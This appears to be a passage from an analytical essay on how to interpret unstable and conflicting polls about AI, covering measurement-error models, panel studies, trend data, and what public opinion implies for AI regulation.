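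Three interviews are enough to estimate it. Let R be the reliability, and let s12 and s23 be the correlations between people's underlying opinions at the first and second interviews, and at the second and third. The correlations between their answers are then

r12 = R × s12

r23 = R × s23

r13 = R × s12 × s23

Error lowers each correlation by the same factor, R, however far apart the interviews are, whereas real changes of opinion accumulate. Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third removes the changes and leaves the reliability:

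R = r12 × r23 / r13

If answers correlate at 0.40 between the first and second interviews, 0.40 between the second and third, and 0.38 between the first and third, the question's reliability is 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.38 = 0.42. Dividing 0.40 by 0.42 gives 0.95, the correlation between people's underlying opinions from one interview to the next. On this reading, people's opinions hardly changed, and their answers look unstable because the question measures those opinions poorly.

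Converse's camp can accept that arithmetic and still disagree about what it means. Suppose 40% of people always repeat their opinion and the other 60% toss a coin at each interview. The correlation between any two interviews is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, so it is 0.40 for everyone together. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.40 and perfectly stable opinions. Achen would say that the question measures everyone's opinion poorly, while Converse would say that most people have no opinion to measure.

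The correlation between rounds is also 0.40 if everyone has a fixed opinion but gives the wrong answer 18.4% of the time. Three rounds of a yes-or-no question can't distinguish this public from the other one, because in both, 550 of every 1,000 people will give the same answer all three times. The results begin to differ only at the fourth interview.

| Four answers from each of 1,000 people | 40% settled, 60% tossing coins | Everyone settled, 18.4% error |
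|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 475 | 445 |
| Three one way, one the other | 300 | 420 |
| Two each way | 225 | 135 |

Achen also argued that educated and politically interested people gave answers with about as much error as everyone else. If the error came from ignorance, their answers should have contained less of it. Later researchers disputed that result.

In a 2001 study, Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi analyzed repeated interviews with Swiss citizens about measures against pollution. They used a mixture model, which estimates how many people of each type a sample contains, and allowed for three types: people who hold an opinion, people who vacillate, and people who change their mind once and stay changed. They found very few of the third type, so answers seldom changed because people had been persuaded, which broadly supports Converse.

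In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder supported Achen's view with a different method. They averaged each person's answers to several questions on the same issue, so that errors in opposite directions cancelled. The more questions they averaged, the more stable people's measured positions were, until those positions were nearly as stable as party loyalty. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k questions as kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), where R is the reliability of one question. With R at 0.42, five questions give 0.78 and ten give 0.88.

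Averaging shows that a public has stable opinions overall, but not that everyone does. Someone who answers ten questions by tossing a coin will average near the middle each time and look like a steady moderate. If 60% of people did that and the rest were consistent, the correlation between earlier and later answers would still rise from 0.40 for a single question to 0.87 for the average of ten.

### What each explanation predicts

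If people have no view of AI and just react to the wording of the question, many will switch answers at random, and a six-month gap will produce about as much switching as a two-month one. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman's theory, in which people answer from whichever considerations come to mind, predicts less switching. In the earlier example, someone with six worries and four hopes gives a worried answer two-thirds of the time, so they have a 44% chance of switching sides between two interviews even if their considerations stay the same. If everybody had the same ten considerations, the correlation between interviews would be zero, because it measures lasting differences between people and there would be none. A correlation well above zero therefore rules out a public whose members all have the same considerations and merely react to the question.

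If the public is ambivalent about AI, people's overall verdicts should be unstable, but their separate ratings of their hopes and fears should be stable. Suppose Ana rates her hopes for AI 4 out of 4 and her fears 3 in March, and the reverse in September. On Pew's question she moves from "more excited" to "more concerned", which looks like a change of mind, though each rating moved by only one point. Her score on Griffin's index of ambivalence is 2.5 both times. If someone answered at random, their two ratings would change about as much as their verdict.

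If there are two camps, few people should move between them. Someone who was alarmed in March and thought the warnings were sincere should say the same in September. If people instead believe in the danger but give it low priority, their belief should hold steady while the problem they name as most important changes with the news. Testing this requires asking the same people about both belief and priority more than once, and apparently no survey has done that for AI.

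### Panels that asked about AI

The best evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed the same 1,241 Americans twice in 2026, about four months apart. It published the correlation between people's first and second answers to four questions. The correlation was 0.64 for whether AI will have a good or bad impact on the United States over the next ten years and 0.55 for support for new data centres in their area. It was 0.56 for how much they had heard about AI and 0.66 for how often they had used it in the past month.

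People's forecasts of AI's effect on the country were thus about as stable as their reports of their own AI use. Some of the changes in reported use must be real, because the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between the interviews. Still, a question about AI's effect on the country over ten years invites far more guesswork than one about last month, so the similar stability suggests that most people had a view to report.

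Two interviews are too few for the three-interview estimate, but they still set limits. In Achen's model, error and real change can only lower a correlation, so the correlation of 0.64 on the national impact question is the lowest its reliability could be. In Converse's model, 0.64 is the share of people with a settled answer, and the other 36% or so answer at random, or fewer if some people really changed their minds. That calculation leaves out 152 panellists, mostly people who were not sure at one interview or the other. Even if all of them had no opinion, more than half of the panel gave settled answers.

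Answers to the two questions also changed by different amounts. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%. The average change among the linked respondents was 12.5 points, so the rise did not come from a change in who answered. Over the same months, the share expecting AI's impact on the country to be negative went from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) describes the movement as "concentrated in one place". People who were picking answers blindly could not have produced a large shift on one question and almost none on the other.

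*Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 5,899 people in Denmark in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, with the same people's answers in 2024. The share who thought the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks fell from 40% to 35%, a net loss of 340 people. But 28% of the sample had either dropped that view (999 people) or adopted it (659 people).

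Those people weren't answering at random, either. Of those who saw mostly benefits in 2022, 58% did so again in 2024, compared with 19% of everyone else. When answers are grouped into "mostly benefits" and everything else, the correlation between the two years is 0.41. That is well below the American figure for AI's impact on the country, as one would expect over two years that included ChatGPT's release, though the questions differ too much for a close comparison. In 2022, 38% of Danes answered "don't know", and 39% did in 2024.

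People who had used ChatGPT by 2024 changed their answers less. Among those who had seen mostly benefits in 2022, 71% of users kept that answer, compared with 52% of non-users. Using AI may have made their opinions firmer, but users were also younger and better educated, and Isaksen and colleagues could not rule out other differences between the groups. The participants had an average age of 65, and nearly half had diabetes, so they don't represent Denmark as a whole.

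Dutch researchers interviewed people more often over a shorter time. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) asked a panel four times between January and October 2023 whether ChatGPT would make society worse (1) or better (7). The average answers were 3.58, 3.32, 3.54 and 3.59. Each person's answer predicted their next one well. Someone one standard deviation more favourable than average in one round tended to be about 0.75 standard deviations more favourable in the next, or 0.65 after adjusting for age, education and similar traits. When the question was how large ChatGPT's effect on society would be, the figure was about 0.5. These figures are regression coefficients, not correlations, so they can't be used in the three-interview formula.

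If most people were torn about AI, their answers on whether ChatGPT will make society better or worse should shift when they are asked again. The Dutch answers shifted little, which is some evidence against widespread, evenly balanced ambivalence, although ChatGPT is a narrower subject than AI.

Testing the ambivalence explanation requires separate ratings of hope and fear, which are rarer. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people through three rounds over more than a year. Their self-reported dependence on AI rose, while both their positive and their negative attitudes weakened. The average positive rating was 3.84 in the first round, 3.90 in the second and 3.65 in the third. A single scale from good to bad would largely have missed this, because the two declines would offset each other. A sample of 114 people is weak evidence about the public, but the direction of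 change is the opposite of growing ambivalence.

Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues had collected a larger data set but were still analysing it. They interviewed an American sample six times, at two-month intervals, between September 2024 and July 2025, asking about their use of generative AI, their attitudes to it and their knowledge of it. Six rounds would be enough both for the three-interview estimate and for distinguishing people who answer at random from people whose answers contain some error.

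No panel study of the general public appears to have compared the same people's answers about AI and human extinction over time, or to have interviewed people about AI both before and after the warnings of September 2026. The closest study is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which matched the answers of 89 people who attended an event at Harvard University. When asked before and after the event for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, 54 gave the same answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The average estimate rose by 6 percentage points.

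People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most, although they had started with estimates similar to those of people who knew more. That fits the idea that people hold opinions about extinction loosely until someone gives them reasons. But the audience chose to attend the Harvard event, and a few hours of argument push people much harder than ordinary life does. The study measures how far people's answers can move in an evening, not how much they drift when nobody is trying to persuade them.

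Questionnaires with many items are more reliable than single questions, as Ansolabehere and colleagues would expect. In *Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad*, 378 Chinese postgraduates completed a scale of attitudes to generative AI twice, and their scores had a correlation of 0.856. *Attitudes towards AI* tested a different, 12-question scale on 490 American online workers. Based on how closely the answers to its questions agreed, the total score had an estimated reliability of 0.93. Applying the averaging formula in reverse gives a reliability of about 0.53 for a typical single question from that scale.

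So much of the instability in answers to single poll questions about AI probably comes from the questions themselves. But neither scale includes a question about how likely AI is to end the human race, and students responding at their instructors' request may answer more carefully than the public.

### Who drops out, and what repeated interviews do

Panels lose members at very different rates, and the people who leave aren't a random selection. The Annenberg panel kept 93% of its members over four months. An online survey of consumer confidence in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) started with 1,999 Americans on 25 September 2026 and had 1,399 of them a month later and 1,036 by late November. The Dutch researchers recruited 2,216 people and had 1,128 in the last round. In Denmark, about 6.5% of the 90,854 people who were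 sent the first survey answered both times.

If people without opinions are more likely to drop out of a panel, those who remain will have more settled views than the public. Suppose a panel begins with 500 people who hold firm views and 500 who answer at random, and 90% of those with firm views return for the second round but only 40% of the others do. The second round then has 450 people with firm views and 200 who answer at random. An analyst who treats them as representative will conclude that 69% of the public have settled opinions, when the true figure is 50%. Every correlation above may be too high for this reason, and the risk is greatest for the Danish and Dutch ones.

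Dropout can also look like a change of opinion. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), a study of AI in museums, interviewed 23 people in 2023 and 19 of them by 2026. Both of the sample's collection researchers left before the 2025 round, and one of them had been among the strongest critics of AI. Resistance seemed to fade in the later interviews, perhaps partly because that critic was gone. Analysts can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of people who stayed and people who left, and can adjust for it by giving more weight to the stayers who most resemble the leavers.

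The interviews themselves may change people, an effect that survey researchers call panel conditioning. According to the museum study, yearly interviews may have led its participants to pay more attention to AI, or to tell the interviewer a neat story of personal growth. Dubèl and colleagues found that some panellists who had heard of ChatGPT in one round denied it in a later one. They may have forgotten, but only people who had heard of ChatGPT were asked further questions about it, so some had probably learned that answering "no" made the survey shorter. The researchers removed them, along with people who failed checks for careless answering. This improved the data but probably also made opinion look steadier.

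Conditioning can mislead the three-interview estimate too. Suppose nobody's opinion changes, but the first interview makes people think, so the reliability of their answers rises from 0.40 at the first interview to 0.60 at the second and third. The correlations will be r12 = 0.49, r23 = 0.60 and r13 = 0.49. The formula gives a reliability of 0.60, which is right for the second interview. But dividing r13 by r23 gives a correlation of 0.82 between opinions at the first two interviews, so an analyst would wrongly report that opinions had shifted.

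Stable answers don't always reflect opinions, either. Someone who agrees with every statement will agree again in six months, so panels, like single surveys, need reversed statements to detect this habit.

### What the trends add

Changes in overall poll results show when a public moved in one direction, but they don't reveal opposite switches that cancel out. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has the longest series on Americans' feelings about AI.

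| Date | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise since 2021 in the share of adults who are "more concerned" came between the surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023, which were less than eight months apart. ChatGPT had come out two weeks before the December survey. Allowing for some sampling error, at least 14% of adults must have moved to "more concerned" between those two surveys. Random answers can't produce such a rise, because they don't lean further one way from one year to the next. If a quarter of the public had been answering at random, the other three-quarters would have had to shift by about 19 points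 to produce the same rise.

The share of Americans who are worried has stayed at about half since 2023. The same people may have been worried for all three years, or equal numbers may have become worried and stopped being worried. Pew could probably tell which, because it draws these samples from a standing panel whose members answer many surveys, and some of them must have answered this question more than once. But it publishes each survey's results separately.

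*Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) compared four of Pew's surveys from 2021 to 2024 and found that only two of nine AI topics appeared in three of them. It also shows how an average can hide a trend. The average answer to the question about excitement and concern was 2.27 in both 2021 and 2024, which matches Pew's percentages if "more excited" counts as 1, "more concerned" as 2 and "equally both" as 3. The share answering "more concerned" rose 14 points, seven from each of the other two answers. One of those answers is numbered below "more concerned" and the other above, so the two shifts cancelled out.

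Ipsos' international survey shows the same pattern. The Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that attitudes have shifted little since a sudden movement between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and that, increasingly, the same people feel both excited and nervous. That supports the ambivalence explanation, but the Monitor doesn't follow individuals over time, so the growing overlap doesn't show whether excited people became nervous or the reverse.

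Answers changed over time in the Bentley–Gallup series but not in Pew's. Gallup reports that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good and Pew asks how AI makes people feel, so people whose feelings were already fixed may still have changed their judgement of AI. Gallup's earlier improvement may also have come from people who had only just begun to use AI and had no firm judgement of it yet.

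Quinnipiac University's question about AI in daily life is the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison for the alarm of September 2026. The answers hardly changed between March and September. Perhaps people had already made up their minds about AI in their own lives and saw no reason to reconsider after warnings about human extinction. Or perhaps some grew more worried while others grew less so, much as liberals' and conservatives' fears of extinction had diverged since 2023. Quinnipiac questioned different people each time, so its polls can't show which happened. It would have had to question the March respondents again in September.

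## What the explanations mean for AI policy

A government that wants AI policy to follow public opinion needs to know which rules people would accept and what they would give up for them. Measuring how frightened people are doesn't help much with this, but some pollsters have asked about it directly.

### What people choose when a question names a cost

In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. That goal is hard to oppose because the question mentioned no downside. But 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed.

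When asked to choose among four options for the pace of development, 47% of respondents also said they wanted to slow down, and 30% wanted to stop work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. So about three-quarters wanted either slower development or a pause on powerful systems. CBS News similarly reported from its own poll that month that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

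Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from 24–28 September. Overall, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Because the shares for human control and innovation add up to about 130%, around 30% or more of respondents must have rated both as highly important.

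The drawbacks in these questions are mild. If 64% of adults think AI is moving too fast, "even if it slows down" describes something most adults want. A Fox News poll of registered voters included a more serious drawback, falling behind other countries. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that eight in ten still preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. None of these polls included a question about accepting higher prices, a smaller pension or a later cure for a disease.

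### Steady in direction, unsteady in size

Overall verdicts on AI depend heavily on wording. The 2026 polls by NBC and HarrisX were 30 points apart on how many voters view AI favourably, and they differed on whether favourable or unfavourable views were more common. Answers within one survey can also conflict. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), more people thought that AI in science and technology would improve ordinary lives (45.4%) than worsen them (34.9%), but more also expected harmful unintended outcomes than valuable ones.

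Answers about the pace of AI vary much less. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said in February that AI was advancing too quickly. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% in a May YouGov poll for *The Economist*. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* puts the share at six in ten among registered voters.

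Answers to questions about rules lean the same way. The table includes results from Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (August 2026) and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels.

| Poll | What the question offered | More caution | Less caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Independent safety standards, even if slower | 86% | 9% |
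| Balara | Careful development, or a rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| Rutgers | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute | Support or oppose national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

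Support for caution ranges from 59% to 86%, a 27-point spread that is almost as wide as the 30-point gap between NBC and HarrisX. Some of that spread reflects real differences between the proposals, whereas NBC and HarrisX asked about much the same thing. The bigger difference is that caution leads by more than two to one in every row, while polls on AI as a whole differ on which side leads. Wording can still reverse caution's lead, as it did in 2024 when the California Chamber of Commerce used a hostile description of Senate Bill 1047.

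Support for an outright stop varies more between polls. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. The survey was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Quinnipiac found 30% support for a stop, but its question also offered slowing down as an option.

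The AI Policy Institute found that support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. It asked the same people about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Similarly, 57% chose a ban on local data centres over centres without AI rules, but 38% chose a ban over centres with such rules.

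These answers are consistent, because a voter can prefer a ban to no rules and also prefer standards to a ban. With 63% holding the first preference and 66% the second, at least 29% must have held both. An official who saw only the 63% would conclude that the public wanted prohibition, even though standards beat both alternatives head to head. But the institute campaigns for caution and wrote the questions. Its standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of control, while its no-regulation option made users responsible for any illegal activity. A rival pollster would probably have found a smaller lead for standards.

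### Does error cancel out?

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether majorities deserve this much attention when many respondents know little. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued that they do. In half a century of American polls, they found that collective opinion on most repeated policy questions changed little, and that when it did change, the reasons were usually understandable. Individuals make mistakes, but random mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

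Suppose a share s of the public has a settled view, and a proportion p of those people support a policy. Everyone else guesses, and a proportion q of the guessers say yes. Total support is then

T = s × p + (1 − s) × q

If 40% of respondents have a settled view, 70% of them favour a policy, and the other 60% guess and split evenly, the poll will show 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 58% in favour. That understates the 70% support among people with a settled view, but the majority is on the correct side. If the wording leads only 30% of the guessers to say yes, the total falls to 46% and the majority disappears, although nobody with a settled view has changed their mind.

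John Zaller and Larry Bartels think the second case is common. Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people draw their considerations mostly from what politicians and journalists say, so when those messages lean one way, people's errors do too. Bartels argued in *Democracy with Attitudes* (2003) that people have loose attitudes but often lack definite preferences for a government to follow. For example, in the General Social Survey of the 1980s, over 60% of Americans said the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", but under 30% said so of "welfare". Neither wording is clearly the right one, so Bartels doubts that a true majority exists.

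For AI, the dispute depends on how many people are guessing. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same Americans twice, their answers on AI's national impact were consistent with about 64% having a settled view. If the same share had a settled view on safety standards, and the other 36% all said yes in Quinnipiac's poll, at least 50 of every 64 people with a settled view, or 78%, would still have supported the standards. Framing can hardly explain a lead of that size, but it could easily explain a lead of five or ten points, which is the kind that decides close legislative fights.

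Zaller's argument also assumes that people hear mostly one side. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that competing frames of similar strength tend to offset each other. People then rely more on their own values. So a question that gives the best case for each side should be a better guide than one that gives neither.

### Thermostats and sleeping opinions

Even a genuine majority can be hard to read over time, because people answer many policy questions relative to what the government is already doing. Christopher Wlezien set this out in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995):

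R = P* − P

Here P* is the amount of policy people want, P is the amount they think they have, and R is their demand for more. If people want rules to be at 7 on a ten-point scale of strictness and think they are now at 2, their demand is 5. If a new law raises the perceived level to 5, demand falls to 2, even though people still want 7. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence spending, where support for increases fell after the build-up of the early 1980s.

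Demand for regulation may drop after a government passes an AI law because the law has satisfied some of that demand, and the government might mistake the drop for a loss of public interest. In the United States, demand may have risen because the administration favoured light regulation. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of respondents saying the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. The rise is only slightly larger than sampling error could produce, and AI also advanced over that year, which may have raised P*.

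Testing the theory requires a poll question that lets people ask for less as well as more. In December 2025, CBS News (2025) asked about the Trump administration's focus on promoting AI development, and 45% said it was too much, 43% about right and 12% not enough. Repeating such a question word for word after a new law could show whether policy had caught up with demand.

The thermostatic model also works only if people notice policy. Few people follow AI legislation closely, so their sense of current policy may be badly out of date.

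V. O. Key argued in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961) that politicians worry less about what people think today than about what might anger them at the next election. Key called this latent opinion. An official might support safety tests that almost nobody is demanding, because after an accident voters would ask who had opposed them. A poll in which 1% name technology as the top problem can't measure latent opinion, but one in which 86% favour safety standards gives a clue about whom voters would blame.

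The reward is uncertain because neither party has the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, thinks the public is waiting to see what politicians do, and that either party could gain by convincing people it has the right approach.

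### What each explanation implies

The four explanations for the conflicting polls would lead a careful government to treat the same majority differently.

| Why the polls conflict | How to read a majority | Policy design | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions produce the conflict | With caution, until it survives opposing wordings and repeated polls | Act on large, steady leads and leave the details to legislators | Mistaking a pollster's description for a mandate |
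| The same people hold both views | As support with conditions attached | Allow development that meets set tests | Treating hope or fear as a complete opinion |
| Different people hold the two views | As one group outnumbering another that still disagrees | Bargain, so that each side gets what it values most | Passing a law that the next majority repeals |
| People believe in the danger but give it low priority | As a sincere preference that decides few votes | Draft rules before a crisis and make lobbying visible | Letting organised interests decide, then overreacting to a disaster |

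If wording is the problem, a legislature can test for it cheaply. It could ask a bill's supporters and opponents to each write a description, run a split-ballot experiment in which each description goes to a random half of respondents, and publish both results. If the same side led with both descriptions, that lead would deserve weight. Support for Senate Bill 1047 would have failed this test, though the evidence comes from two separate surveys rather than one experiment. Legislatures can also use trends in questions whose wording stays the same, because a loaded phrase repeated every year distorts the level of support more than the change in it.

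Public ambivalence is a reason to write rules that allow AI under certain conditions. Ambivalent people's overall opinion of AI may change with the last thing they read, but the conditions they place on its use may be more stable. Rutgers found that 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. A law requiring a human decision in such cases would suit people who both use AI and distrust it. Many people who are hopeful about AI also want more regulation. Early in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 43% of those who expected a very positive impact from AI thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative one.

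Conditions can also hide disagreement. "Develop it if it is safe" appeals both to people who think today's systems would pass a safety test and to people who think no system ever could. Legislators still have to choose the test, and their choice will disappoint one of these groups.

If the polls reflect opposed camps, policymakers would need to work out what each camp could trade. The parties are close on the main safety measures in the AI Policy Institute's survey. For example, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. They differ more on export controls, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported, and on coordinating standards with allies, which 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported. A bill could keep the support of both groups by combining safety tests with tighter export controls. However,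 a package that satisfies both camps may include measures unrelated to the danger.

The low priority people give AI creates a different problem, since those who contact legislators about it are mostly people with money or jobs at stake. In a 2014 study of 1,779 proposed changes in American policy, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect once they accounted for the preferences of affluent people and organised interests. Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans agree on most proposals, so ordinary people often get what they want anyway. On AI the two groups may differ somewhat. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found in seven countries that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others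 did.

Issues that get little attention can also become urgent quickly. In the United States, Senator Estes Kefauver spent three years pressing for stricter drug laws against industry resistance. In the summer of 1962, news spread that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects abroad, and Congress unanimously passed a drug law in October. The law required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. That requirement had little to do with thalidomide's dangers, but it was already in Kefauver's bill. People who have a bill drafted before a disaster will have a large say in the response.

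### Has AI policy followed opinion?

Policy and public opinion move together fairly often. In a 1983 study, Page and Shapiro compared changes in American opinion with later changes in policy, and found that when policy changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. This doesn't prove that opinion caused the changes, because politicians can persuade the public, and events can change both opinion and policy.

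The evidence on AI is mixed. Lundgren and Tallberg ran their experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, which differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The experiment varied these features at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

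Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, about four times the effect of either other feature. That corresponds to people choosing about 56% of safety-first proposals and 44% of innovation-first ones. This lead is much narrower than Quinnipiac's 86% to 9%, partly because the proposals also differed in other ways, and partly because choosing safety here meant giving up an emphasis on innovation. Preference for safety was weakest in China, where the difference could have been due to chance.

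Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to companies, fits public preferences worst, even among American respondents. The European Union's approach comes closest. But the comparison reduces each country's laws to three broad features, so it can't show whether people would like a particular law.

American legislators have sometimes acted in line with the polls. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a provision meant to keep states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Opponents had circulated polls showing it was unpopular, including one from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. State officials of both parties also objected, and senators had their own reasons to defend state powers, so the polls were at most one influence. In December the president signed an executive order directing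 the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

Governors have tended to accept weaker versions of popular bills. A year after vetoing Senate Bill 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In New York, sponsors of the RAISE Act, which covers the safety of the most advanced models, cited a poll in which more than 80% of residents supported it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The low-priority explanation would predict this, since a popular bill can pass while companies influence the details that voters don't follow.

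Officials' opinions moved in the same direction as the public's during the early surge of interest in AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys could have shifted both officials' and the public's opinions without either group influencing the other.

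### President Trump's change of tone

Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 may appear to show a leader following the polls. On 14 September, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". The same day, he rejected calls for regulation and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). By 9 November, a Reuters report carried the headline *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

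According to 凤凰网's *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of that report, Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI's dangers were manageable. He offered to work with Democrats on safeguards and said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. It remained unclear which measures he would accept.

Between the two statements, polls found that majorities were worried about AI, 67% of adults in the AP-NORC survey disapproved of Trump's handling of it, and Republicans lost ground in the elections of 3 November. This timing is consistent with Trump responding to public opinion, but he may instead have been responding to advisers or to the heads of leading AI companies, who had called for a slowdown.

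The change was also more gradual than the two quotations imply. 凤凰网's *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026) reports that Trump had already said in September that the Justice Department and other agencies would deal with AI risks if necessary. On 29 September, the president and a group of AI company leaders signed an accord that included internal and external reviews of the technology (Associated Press, in Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Quinnipiac published its poll the next day and AP-NORC nine days later, so those two polls can't have prompted the accord, but the CBS and Politico polls came early enough to have done so.

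The investor Michael Burry argued that Trump had earlier opposed a slowdown because the economy depended on the AI boom. If Burry is right, public opinion might win safeguards that cost the industry little, but not a pause. The dates alone cannot show how much the polls mattered, though internal memos or participants' accounts could help settle the question.

### Deliberative polls

One way to meet Zaller and Bartels' objection is to poll people after they have had time to think. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, designed the deliberative poll for this purpose in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample, send participants briefing materials that experts on different sides have checked, and bring them together for a day or more. Participants discuss the issue in small moderated groups and question competing experts, then answer the same survey again. The organisers compare the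 two sets of answers, ideally alongside those of a control group.

Deliberative polling has influenced policy outside AI. Between 1996 and 1998, Texas electricity companies held deliberative polls on energy. The share of participants willing to pay a little more each month for renewable power rose from 52% to 84%, and in 1999 the state required utilities to add renewable capacity. Other pressures also favoured the law, but the polls gave regulators information that an ordinary poll could not, because participants had learned what the alternatives cost before they answered.

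The best-known use of the method on AI is a forum that Meta ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023. In it, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met online to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. Participants generally became more positive about AI's effects. Majorities in each country accepted chatbots that use past conversations to improve their answers, and chatbots that seem human, as long as users know about it. One would expect such conditional opinions from ambivalent people, and a single question about whether chatbots are good or bad would have missed them.

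The forum has limits as a guide to AI policy. Meta, which makes chatbots, paid for it and chose its subject, and the questions did not concern human extinction. People who agree to spend hours discussing AI are probably more interested in it than those who decline. Whoever writes the briefing materials decides which considerations participants hear first, so the materials can influence answers much as the wording of a poll question can. Independent funders and a public record of disputes over the materials would reduce that risk.

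A deliberative poll estimates what the public would think if it were well informed, but most voters who judge the government at the next election will not have taken part. If 1,500 people come to accept a trade-off after a weekend's discussion, the rest of the country may still reject it. Officials could use the result to see which arguments persuade people, but they would then have to make those arguments to the public themselves.

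### Should polls decide on a technical risk?

Critics of basing policy on polls say that how dangerous AI is is a question of fact that a majority can't settle. Judging whether a system could evade its operators' control requires evidence about that system, which most people have never examined. The public's estimates of extinction risk also vary widely with the answer scale a poll uses. Even specialists struggle to decide which tests are informative, and a test the public favors might give false reassurance.

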